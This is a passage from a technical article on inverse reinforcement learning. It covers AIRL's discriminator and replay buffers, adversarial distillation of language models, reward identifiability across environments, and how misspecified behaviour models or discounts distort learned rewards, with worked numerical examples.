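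Another version removes the state term at any stage of training. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proposed a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories and includes the generator's probability of each one. The expert and the generator face the same starting conditions and dynamics, so these cancel from the ratio of their trajectory probabilities, leaving only the action probabilities. The generator's action probabilities are known, so the optimal discriminator can use the same learned function whatever the generator is. Finn and colleagues hoped this would make training more stable.

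In practice, whole trajectories vary so much that the estimates are very noisy. Fu and colleagues compared this version with AIRL, using 50 demonstrations per task. On a simulated swimming robot it scored −10.6, close to the −11.5 of random behaviour, while AIRL scored 139.1 and the expert 141.1. On a four-legged robot it scored 460.6 against AIRL's 1,238.6. They found that a discriminator trained on trajectories easily overfits. *f-IRL* (2020) also attributes the poor results to high variance, and describes AIRL's discriminator as estimating a ratio of state-action frequencies instead.

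AIRL's one-step form is therefore a compromise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls it a local surrogate and stresses that the classifier for whole trajectories does not literally reduce to one step. Fu and colleagues justify the one-step form by showing that the discriminator's gradient takes the same form as the gradient for maximum-entropy fit. Arenz and Neumann reply that the two gradients coincide only after training converges, and only if the generator matches the demonstrations perfectly. They still defend AIRL, because in their derivation f already contains the previous generator, so maximising f plus entropy includes the penalty for moving away from it. This matches the one-state example, where the policy proportional to exp(f) is the expert's.

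The state term matters less in the common language-model setup where the prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action. The expert and the generator answer the same prompts, so their state frequencies match from the start. In the ideal case, AIRL's form would then entirely remove the generator's effect on the learned reward. If the discriminator instead scores each word in turn, the state frequencies can differ, because the state includes the text written so far.

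### Where one side has no samples

The formula ln p − ln q has no finite value when either frequency is zero. If only the expert produces x, the ideal D is 1 and the reward is infinite. If only the generator produces x, the ideal D is 0 and the reward is minus infinity. If neither does, x contributes nothing to the loss, so the discriminator can output any value there.

Finite samples produce the same problem even when the true frequencies are positive. The C-light generator picks C 1% of the time, so a batch of 100 of its samples has a 37% chance of containing no C, while 100 expert samples will contain about ten. If the generator's batch has no C, a flexible discriminator can keep lowering its loss by raising its log-odds for C, and the size of the reward depends on regularisation and on when training stops. If C appears once in the generator's batch and ten times in the expert's, the reward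 is about 2.3. Two more occurrences in the generator's batch would reduce it to about 1.2, roughly half.

Small sets of demonstrations cause the opposite error. The expert picks C 10% of the time, but a set of ten expert choices has a 35% chance of containing no C. When C is missing, any generator that ever picks it will get a strongly negative reward for it.

Including the generator's probabilities doesn't solve this, since AIRL still has to learn f from samples. Finn and colleagues discuss the problem for guided cost learning, an earlier method that uses generator samples to estimate the normalising constant of the maximum-entropy model. If the generator misses some high-reward trajectories, that estimate can have very high variance. To address this, they mix demonstrations and generated samples in equal parts. The mixture covers the states the expert visited, but it adds no information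 about states that neither the expert nor the generator visits.

Those places matter most late in training, when the generator no longer makes its early mistakes. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, tested how the discriminator scores such mistakes on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained GAIL and saved the discriminator every five rounds. Separately, they trained a policy on the true reward and kept its data from every stage of training. Then they scored all of this data with each saved discriminator.

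The early discriminators were better at recognising that the clumsy data did not come from the expert. The final one failed to recognise this and gave the clumsy data a higher reward than the skilled data. Luo and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when they train on new data. That seems plausible, since by the end neither the expert nor the generator produced clumsy running, so the loss no longer penalised high rewards for it. The experiment covers only one task, but it shows that the reversal in the three-action example can also occur in a trained network.

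### Old samples as a different generator

One remedy is to keep some of the old samples in a buffer. The derivation above holds for any distribution that supplies the "not expert" examples, so q becomes the mixture in the buffer. This effectively changes the generator the discriminator learns against, even though the policy being trained is the same.

For example, suppose half of the "not expert" samples come from the C-light generator and half from an earlier, uniform one. In the mixture, A, B and C have probabilities 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17. Their rewards become 0.21, −0.27 and −0.54, which restores the true order.

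However, this reward is wrong as a correction to the current generator. The C-light generator picks C only 1% of the time, compared with the expert's 10%, and multiplying its probabilities by exp(reward) lowers C further, to 0.5%. The improved order also depends on which old samples are in the buffer. If the B-heavy generator's samples replaced the uniform ones, C would still have the highest reward, 0.60.

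Replay can also push a perfect imitator away from the expert. If the current generator matches the expert exactly but half of the "not expert" samples are drawn uniformly, the rewards are 0.30, −0.29 and −0.77 instead of zero. One update would raise the generator's probability of A from 70% to 83%.

Kostrikov and colleagues note that importance weights would restore the comparison with the current policy by counting each old sample according to how likely that policy is to produce it. They left the weights out because the probabilities are hard to estimate and the weights can make the updates very noisy. They found that the algorithm worked well without them. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) adds that the unweighted version does not guarantee successful imitation, especially when the behaviour in the buffer is far from the current policy's.

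*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) avoids part of the problem by adding replayed samples, with a weight of 0.1, to both sides of the comparison. When the generator matches the expert, the two mixtures are identical, so the expert's policy remains optimal.

AIRL also needs the probability in its discriminator to be that of the mixture that produced the samples. Finn and colleagues suggest computing it by combining the densities of the past generators. Otherwise f compensates for the mismatch between the two probabilities. For example, if half the "not expert" samples are C-light and half are uniform, but the formula contains only the C-light generator's probabilities, the ideal f puts C 5.1 below A, while the true difference is 1.95.

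Luo and colleagues compared GAIL with and without a buffer of all past samples. They measured reward consistency, the share of policy updates on which the learned and true rewards agreed on whether the policy had improved. The buffer raised consistency from 0.26 to 0.65 on a four-legged robot, from 0.60 to 0.74 on a walking robot and from 0.70 to 0.75 on a hopping robot, but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.33 on HalfCheetah. These tests also varied the strength of gravity, so forgetting was not the only difficulty for the learned rewards.

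Their own method averages the rewards of all the discriminators saved during training, so that early ones can still score clumsy behaviour. Its consistency was between 0.91 and 0.94 on all four tasks. The method also removes information about the dynamics from the discriminator's inputs, so the consistency cannot be attributed to averaging alone. In a separate test on HalfCheetah, though, saving more discriminators generally gave better results.

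### Persistent negatives for language models

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) studies the same dependence in language models. In distillation, a smaller student model (the generator) learns to imitate a stronger teacher (the expert). The provider releases only the teacher's replies, not their probabilities, so a discriminator has to supply the reward.

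This discriminator compares replies in pairs. For each prompt it gives a score r to one teacher reply and one student reply, and its loss is ln(1 + exp(r(student reply) − r(teacher reply))). To find the ideal scores, take any two possible replies, i and j. The pairing with i from the teacher and j from the student has probability τ(i)q(j), where τ is the teacher's distribution and q is the distribution behind the student replies. The opposite pairing has probability τ(j)q(i). The loss for these two replies depends only on the difference between their scores, and it is lowest when

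r(i) − r(j) = ln[τ(i)q(j)] − ln[τ(j)q(i)]

The score ln(τ/q), again the log ratio of expert to generator, meets this condition for every pair at once, and still does if any constant for the prompt is added. The theorem assumes a finite set of replies, all with positive probability, and a discriminator that can represent any function.

Ma and colleagues note that if every student reply is fresh, q changes after each update, and so does the ideal reward. They also describe a coverage gap. If a student that used to invent facts starts refusing to answer after an update, the discriminator then gets little training on invented facts, even though the student may well produce them again.

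Their remedy is a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons, about 16 steps' worth, each with its prompt, teacher reply and student reply. Half of each discriminator batch comes from the pool. These comparisons replace fresh ones, so the amount of discriminator training stays the same. The student learns only from its fresh replies.

They illustrate the effect with two kinds of reply. The teacher gives the good kind 80% of the time and the current student 20%, so the ideal scores differ by ln 16, or 2.77. If half the batch comes from recent students that gave each kind half of the time, the difference shrinks to 2.01. This change would have almost no effect in their training method, which rescales the rewards within each group of eight replies to the same prompt. With only two reward values, rescaling removes the size of the gap. As they acknowledge, the pool of recent students' replies affects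 the current student only when it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores, which takes at least three kinds of reply.

They also prove that the pool can reduce the error in the learned reward if it lowers the variance by more than the squared bias it adds, but they assume this condition and do not measure it. The error is the distance from the ideal reward against the current student, so reducing it gives a better correction to that student but does not bring the reward closer to the teacher's goals.

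The experiments used two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 192,014 replies from GPT-5 Chat. The baseline was the same adversarial method with only fresh student replies. Three judge models scored each student's answers against reference answers on four sets of prompts, where a score of 50 means parity. The pool raised the average score over the four sets by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge. For example, the average rose from 42.6 to 43.9 with Qwen as the student and the newer of the two Qwen models as the judge.

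The pool did better in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, though the gains were small. The combinations share prompts, reference answers and scoring instructions, and each method had three training runs per student, so these are not 24 independent tests.

The pool also seems to have steadied the discriminator. Its accuracy is the share of fresh pairs in which it scores the teacher's reply higher, so the formula 1/2 + TV/2 doesn't apply to it. In one run of 748 updates, average accuracy barely changed with the pool, from 0.894 to 0.903, but its standard deviation fell from 0.087 to 0.068, and it dropped below 50% once instead of six times. Ma and colleagues caution that each discriminator faced a different student, so differences between the students may partly explain the steadier accuracy.

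In a direct comparison of the two rewards, both final discriminators scored the same replies, eight for each of 128 new prompts, all from the model that both runs started from. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores within each group of eight averaged 0.803, so the rewards were similar but ordered some of the replies differently. The test used only one pair of discriminators, and two runs of the same method with different random seeds might also disagree, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the pool.

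## Different rewards that fit the same demonstrations equally well

Many rewards fit the same demonstrations equally well, even when the demonstrations are unlimited and cover every state, so that we know the expert's action probabilities exactly. This remains true when we also know that the expert is noisily optimal, as in the maximum-entropy model, and how noisy she is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the expert's reward in this situation partially identifiable.

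Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for all the rewards that fit. Choose any number v(s) for each state. With the noise level set to 1, the reward

r(s, a) = ln π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the expert's policy π_E. Here T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Every reward on states and actions that fits has this form, and v is then the expert's value function under it, meaning the total she can expect from each state onwards. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only k − 1 numbers per state, because the action probabilities sum to 1, so one number per state remains free.

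### Changes that leave behaviour the same

The table lists the changes to the reward that may not be detectable from demonstrations in one environment. The potential h assigns a number to each state.

| Change | New reward | Effect if the dynamics change |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant | r + c | None |
| Rescaling | k·r, with k above 0 | None for a perfectly optimal expert |
| Potential shaping | r + γh(s′) − h(s) | None |
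| Moving reward onto actions | r + γ·(average h(s′) after the action) − h(s) | The best action may change |
| Redistributing among next states | Any reward with the same average over s′ | The best action may change |

Adding a constant c to the reward is harmless unless the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. This change is a special case of shaping, with h equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

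Rescaling the rewards is undetectable only if the expert is perfectly optimal or we don't know how noisy she is. The noisily optimal expert who picked A, B and C 70%, 20% and 10% of the time would pick them 91%, 7% and 2% of the time if her rewards doubled and her noise level stayed the same.

Along a trajectory, the h(s′) that potential shaping adds at one step cancels, after discounting, the h(s) it subtracts at the next. Only −h of the starting state remains, and no action can affect that, so potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics. Fu and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that no other addition to a reward is certain to preserve them when the dynamics are unknown.

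If the learned reward depends on the state and action but not on the next state, the shaping term has to use the average of h(s′) over the states the action leads to, calculated with the old dynamics. The terms no longer cancel if the action later leads somewhere else. Redistribution has the same problem. If an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 2 in one room and 0 in the other fits as well as a reward of 1 in both, but the expected rewards differ once the probabilities change.

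### Food or left

A hallway has a room on each side. The left room has food, the right room is empty, and both lead only back to the hallway. The true reward is 10 in the food room and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going left earns the expert 10 one step later, which is worth 9 now, so she goes right only about once in 8,100 choices. In most sets of demonstrations, she always goes left.

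Now set h to 10 in the food room and 0 elsewhere, and move the reward onto actions, as in the three-state world of Fu and colleagues. The reward for food falls to 0 and the reward for going left rises to 9, but the expert goes left exactly as often. Other values of h divide the reward differently:

| h in the food room | Reward for going left | Reward for food | Advantage of left over right | Same advantage if the rooms are swapped |
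|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 | −9 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 18 | −10 | 9 | 27 |

All four rewards fit the demonstrations equally well. Under the fourth, the expert dislikes food but enjoys going left enough to put up with it. If somebody swaps the rooms, an agent trained on the first reward turns right, towards the food, one trained on the second has no preference, and one trained on the third or fourth keeps going left to the empty room.

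Once the generator matches the expert, the ideal f in AIRL's basic discriminator is ln π_E, which is the reward given by Cao and colleagues' formula when v is 0 everywhere. In the hallway, this reward is almost 0 for going left and about −9 for going right, and in both rooms it is 0. It describes the expert's habit, so an agent trained on it after the swap would miss the food.

### AIRL's recovery theorem

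To separate the goal from the habit, Fu and colleagues don't let the learned reward depend on actions. They keep the discriminator's formula but split f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The learned reward is g, and h absorbs the shaping. They prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the expert's value function plus a constant, under these conditions:

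- The true reward depends only on the state, as g does.
- The dynamics are deterministic, so a state and an action fix the next state.
- All states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.
- The generator matches the expert and the discriminator is at its optimum, so D is one half everywhere.

As at the start of this section, the theorem also assumes that the expert is noisily optimal, the discount is known, and the demonstrations cover every state.

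The proof compares two expressions for f. At the optimum f equals ln π_E, which is the expert's advantage. With a state-only reward and deterministic dynamics, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the expert's value function. Therefore

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Moving everything that depends on s′ to one side gives

g(s) − r(s) − h(s) + V(s) = γ(V(s′) − h(s′))

The left side doesn't depend on s′, so V − h must be the same in every state that can follow s. Since all states are linked, it is the same everywhere. So h equals V plus a constant, and g must equal r plus a constant. If the dynamics are random, the argument doesn't work as written, because the advantage averages over next states while f uses only the one that occurred.

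The hallway example shows why the states have to be linked. The two rooms are linked because the hallway leads to both, but no state leads to both the hallway and a room, so the hallway is not linked to them. We can therefore add 9 to the hallway's reward and subtract 10 from each room's, which gives 9 for the hallway, 0 for the food room and −10 for the empty room, and the advantage of going left is still 9. This reward still works after the swap, but it fails if the agent can later wait in the hallway, because waiting earns 9 at every step while fetching food earns 9 and 0 in turn, so the agent never eats. If the expert had been able to wait from the start, the hallway would have led to all three states, and they would all have been linked.

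### Rewards that depend on actions

Suppose the expert enjoys going left and doesn't care about food. AIRL's g can't represent this preference because it is restricted to states, but it can represent a reward of 10 for food, which predicts the same behaviour. Training can then reach its optimum, with D equal to one half everywhere, and return the wrong goal without any sign of the error in the demonstrations.

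Sometimes no state-only reward fits the demonstrations. If two doors lead to the same room and the expert prefers the lighter door, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) is the same for both doors, but the log-probabilities of her choosing each door differ.

Letting g depend on actions brings back the original ambiguity. Fu and colleagues compared the state-only and action-dependent versions in small environments with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. The true reward was 1 for any action in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. The state-only version recovered this reward, even though the environments probably don't meet the theorem's conditions because their transitions are random. The action-dependent version returned a shaped advantage, and a policy trained on it with new transition probabilities did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

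EconIRL's *AIRL*, a documentation page for a software package that estimates rewards from choices, describes a test designed to meet the theorem's conditions. The synthetic expert has 16 states, four actions and a state-only reward built from four features. The estimator receives 24,000 observations, the transition probabilities and the same four features. After 150 rounds, the total variation distance between the learned and true policies is 0.006. The reward error is larger, about 0.10 on a normalised scale, so a nearly perfect policy does not guarantee an equally accurate reward.

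EconIRL also calculates regret after the reward shifts, the transitions change, or an action is removed. Regret is at most 0.005 in all three cases. However, EconIRL calculates it by running the already learned policy in the changed environment, without training a new policy on the learned reward. The low regret therefore shows that the old policy remained good after these changes, but it is not direct evidence that the reward transfers.

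EconIRL's *Simulation Study* adds a second case in which the reward depends on actions. AIRL fails every check in that case, which EconIRL's developers call "a structural failure, not a tuning problem". For such cases, EconIRL's *Identification Boundary* recommends AIRL-Het, a method by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) that fixes the reward of one action, the anchor, at zero. Knowing the reward of one action in every state gives us one equation for each free number v(s), which removes the ambiguity. But the reward we assume for the anchor has to be correct. If we fix the rewards for going right and for leaving either room at zero, we infer a reward of 9 for going left from the hallway demonstrations, even if the expert only wants food.

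### Disputes over the conditions

Fu and colleagues also extend their theorem to random dynamics, claiming that if all states are linked, any state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy equals the true reward plus a constant. Cao and colleagues show that linking is not enough. In a world with a single action that can lead to any state, all states are linked, but every agent behaves identically, so behaviour contains no information about the reward. Fu and colleagues' proof fails because, with random dynamics, the actions in a state need only lead to the same average potential, and the individual next states can still have different potentials.

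This counterexample doesn't contradict the deterministic theorem, because a single deterministic action gives each state only one successor, so no two different states are linked. Cao and colleagues prove that linking is necessary and sufficient if the dynamics are deterministic. The same is true of random dynamics if each state has as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

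Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different condition. They average the transition probabilities over the expert's actions to get a matrix P, and require P − I to have rank |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The condition fails if there are two separate sets of states that the expert can never leave once it enters them. In their example, the expert moves from a middle state to each of three states, including the middle one, with probability one third, and never leaves the other two. All three states are linked, but the rank is 1 instead of the required 2.

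Whether this example defeats the linking condition depends on how the expert's actions affect the next state, which P leaves out. If the next state is random whatever she does, we can learn nothing about the reward from her behaviour. But if she has three actions that each lead with certainty to a different state, and she chooses them equally often, then she values all three states equally, and the reward is identified up to a constant by Cao and colleagues' result.

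The rank condition can also hold when the reward cannot be recovered. Suppose a world has two buttons with identical effects, and either can lead to any state. P − I has the required rank, but the expert presses both buttons equally often under every state-only reward. We can infer from an expert's choices only how the consequences of her actions differ, and averaging over the actions removes those differences.

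Zhang and colleagues also argue that the generator's training algorithm matters. They assume an expert who maximises reward without an entropy bonus. If the generator's algorithm adds one, as soft actor-critic does, their formula for the learned reward gains a term that depends on the dynamics. The extra term doesn't arise in Fu and colleagues' proof because they treat the expert and the learner alike.

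*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) calls the rank condition necessary and sufficient as the discount approaches 1, and argues that it nearly always holds in large environments. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou draw transition matrices at random and show that P − I almost certainly has the required rank when there are many states. They conclude that poor transfer comes from the training algorithm and not from AIRL itself. The two-button world is a problem for this argument too. Their basic random model also lets every state lead to every other, whereas a car can only reach nearby positions in one step. They do extend the analysis to environments with known obstacles.

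### Several environments or discount factors

We can narrow down the candidates by observing the expert when her actions have different consequences. If she goes right after somebody swaps the rooms, she wants food. We could also observe a less patient expert with the same reward. If she wanted food, a discount of 0.5 would reduce the value of food one step away to 5, so she would go right about once in 150 choices. If her reward were 9 for going left, she would still go right only once in 8,100.

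Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate "representational" ambiguity, which they consider superficial, from "experimental" ambiguity, which further observations can remove. They show that when the learner can choose the environments, the number it needs grows only logarithmically with the problem's size and the required precision. In a maze, their method did much better than methods that observe a single environment.

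Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to identify the reward of a noisily optimal expert. Each environment gives a formula for the reward that contains an unknown value function, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action. With n states and k actions, that gives n × k equations for 2n unknowns. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

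Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the equations as a matrix and prove that the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. A computer can check this condition. In 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. On a grid of 100 cells, the reward could be identified up to a constant by observing experts with two different amounts of random slipping, or two experts with different discounts in the same grid.

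In the hallway example, adding either the swapped rooms or the less patient expert gives a rank of 4, one short of the required 5. Either addition is enough to tell whether the expert wants food or likes going left, but we still don't know the hallway's reward relative to the rooms. Combining the original and swapped environments with a third, in which going right leads back to the hallway, would determine that too.

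Some ambiguity remains however many environments we observe. A driver can't affect the weather, so we cannot fully infer from her driving how much she dislikes rain. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identified, even up to a constant, if the state includes a variable that changes independently of everything else, including the expert's actions. The learned reward may still be good enough to train a policy in a new environment. In a grid with wind, demonstrations under four different wind distributions did not identify the reward, but the learned reward was enough to train an optimal policy under other wind distributions.

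Prior knowledge about the reward can also help. In a 400-state model of a company's investment, two environments gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment), the same demonstrations identified it exactly. All of these results assume that the experts share one reward. They also depend on knowing the dynamics accurately, since small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change a matrix's rank.

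Training against a different generator does not add this kind of data. Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit depends on the expert's policy, the dynamics and the discount, but not on the generator. Every generator in the original hallway finds the food on the left. A clumsy one may visit the empty room more often, and its samples may improve our estimate of where the actions lead, but they can't show what the expert would do if the food were on the right. Running the generator in the swapped hallway doesn't help if all the demonstrations come from the original one. Changing the discount in the training settings doesn't help either, because it changes our assumption about the expert's patience without adding observations of a less patient expert.

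Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) note in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some ambiguity remains even when the expert actively helps the learner, if both stay in one environment. With a new generator, training may still return a different one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. One run might return the reward for food and another the reward for going left, and the demonstrations would be equally probable under both.

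## Fit depends on the assumed link between reward and behaviour

Fit is the probability of the demonstrations given a reward and a behaviour model. We can't calculate it from the reward alone, because knowing that an expert values one action at 2 and another at 1 doesn't tell us how often she picks each. Even if we know that she is noisily optimal and how noisy she is, many rewards fit equally well. If we don't know her behaviour model, the rewards that fit equally well include the exact opposite of hers.

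For N recorded choices, we can write fit as an average log-likelihood:

fit = (1/N) Σ ln P(action | state, reward, behaviour model)

Take the expert who picks actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose that an agent with noise level n picks each action with probability proportional to exp(reward/n), or exp(−reward/n) if it prefers low reward. Here are five possible explanations of her choices:

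| Reward for A, B, C | Behaviour model | Predicted choices | Fit per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1.25, −1.95 | Prefers high reward, noise 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 0, −2.51, −3.89 | Prefers high reward, noise 2 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 0, 1.25, 1.95 | Prefers low reward, noise 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 0, 0, 0 | Fixed habit, ignores reward | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 0, −1.25, −1.95 | Prefers high reward, noise 2 | 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 | −0.87 |

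The first four pairs predict exactly the observed frequencies, so they all score 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.80. The difference between the first two is harmless because both rewards rank the actions in the same order. The third pair's reward is dangerous because a new policy trained to maximise it will always pick C, the expert's least favourite action according to the first pair.

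The behaviour model is an assumption about the expert, whereas the generator is the policy in training. They are easy to confuse because, in maximum-entropy methods, a fully trained generator behaves as the behaviour model predicts an expert with the current reward would. An undertrained generator imitates that hypothetical expert badly, but this doesn't change how the real expert chose her actions. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) deals with the case where the policies available to the learner don't include the expert's. A larger generator might solve that problem, but it can't correct a wrong assumption about how the expert's actions depend on reward.

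### What held-out likelihood can decide

Held-out likelihood measures fit on demonstrations kept out of training. It can show that a model has memorised its training demonstrations, and it can rule out a pair that predicts the wrong frequencies. The last pair in the table scores about 0.07 lower per choice than the other four, so 100 held-out choices will typically be about 1,000 times more probable under any of those four.

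No amount of held-out data can separate those four, because they all predict the same choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* makes this point about rewards alone, and it also applies to pairs of a reward and a behaviour model.

New environments help less when we don't know the behaviour model. An expert who still goes to the food after somebody swaps the hallway's two rooms may like food, or she may dislike it and always choose what she likes least. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment.

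### Any reward fits under some planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) develops this into a general argument. The paper calls the behaviour model a planner, a rule that turns a reward into a policy. To separate this problem from a shortage of data, it assumes the observer already knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation.

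Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that produces the policy from the reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy.

The second step concerns the regret from acting on a wrong guess. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the observer follows, its regret under some reward is at least half of the worst possible regret. Comparing a reward with its negative shows why. Under the first, a policy's regret is how far its return falls below the best return, and under the second, it is how far that same return is above the worst. The two regrets add up to the whole range, so at least one must be half the range or more. In the three-action example, always picking A has no regret under the first reward and a regret of 1.95 under its negative. A coin toss between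 A and C has a regret of about 0.97 under both.

This is a statement about the worst case and doesn't show that the harmful reward is likely. Most people would find it far-fetched that an expert consistently pursues what she hates, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations.

### Why simplicity may not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Any pair that fits must contain at least about as much information as the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. Three "degenerate" pairs come close to this minimum:

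- a planner that always outputs the person's policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

The second pair makes her perfectly rational, and the third makes her wrong at every step. A short program can build any of these pairs from the policy. Another short program can reverse both the reward in the true pair and the planner's response to it, so the pair with the opposite reward is about as simple as the true one.

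The argument depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true pair has the one-character code "0" and every other pair has a very long code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as changing a sign have short programs. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Switching between two languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

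They also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that a realistic planner has to contain a lot of detail about human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to reproduce such differences. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time, so the policy alone may not determine which pair we would call reasonable.

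I find this conjecture the weakest part of the argument. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour in every situation might work by running her real decision procedure on her real goals. The degenerate pairs would then need the same program plus extra code, which would make the true pair slightly simpler. Whether this difference matters depends on the constants that Armstrong and Mindermann set aside. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less probable. Even so, reversing both signs takes very little code, and the program wouldn't have labels showing which part represents her goals.

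Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They conclude that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. They hope that a small set of these assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

They also suggest looking at how the person reaches a decision. Suppose a poker player calls with a full house. Her cards suggest that she will win, but her opponent's confidence suggests that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She may trust her cards and want the money, or she may trust his confidence and want to flatter him by letting him win. If we could see that she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they exceed one half, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would first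 have to establish that the quantity we observe is her estimate of winning, which is difficult in a human brain.

### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

In practice, the behaviour model that researchers assume is never exactly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies how much this matters. Suppose the expert follows one behaviour model while the analyst assumes another. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward that explains the expert's policy under the assumed model. The assumed model is robust to the error if every such reward is close enough to the true one. "Close enough" can mean that both rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

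Skalse and Abate examine three common models. Under the optimality model, the expert takes only the best actions. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action rises exponentially with the return from taking it and then acting optimally. Under maximum causal entropy, the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
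|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Any expert who sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often | Wrong noise level only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Wrong noise level only |
| Optimality | None | None |

For example, an expert might pick option A 70% of the time because it is best, and choose between B and C by a rule unrelated to reward. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still learn that A is best but may rank B and C incorrectly.

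*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, using the optimality model, originally chose among rewards by requiring the expert to beat every alternative policy by a margin.

None of the three models tolerates wrong dynamics, and none tolerates a wrong discount except in environments where actions make no difference. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) strengthens this result with a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. None of the models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned and true rewards, however small the error in the discount or dynamics.

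We can add numbers to their three-state example to see why. An expert can go straight home for a reward of 0, or stop at a shop on the way. The trip to the shop gives her 0 and the trip home from it gives her 1, so with her discount of 0.90, the detour is worth 0.9. Now suppose the analyst assumes a discount of 0.89. A reward of 178.9 for the first trip and −200 for the second also makes the detour worth 178.9 − 178 = 0.9, so it explains her choices perfectly. But with the correct discount of 0.90, this reward makes the detour worth 178.9 − 180 = −1.1, and an agent trained on it with that discount would go straight home.

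If the agent is trained in the same environment with the same wrong discount of 0.89, the errors in the reward and the discount cancel, and the agent will value the detour as the expert does. The mistake becomes visible only when someone corrects the discount or interprets the learned rewards as the expert's preferences.

Assuming the wrong dynamics can reverse the inferred goal. In another of their examples, an expert walks on a grid with a slippery floor, so a step to the right goes straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Suppose moving straight right gives a reward of −1 and each rightward diagonal gives 2, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. The average reward for stepping right is 1, so the expert steps right. An analyst who thinks the floor isn't slippery will conclude that she likes moving straight right, but on such a floor she would go left.

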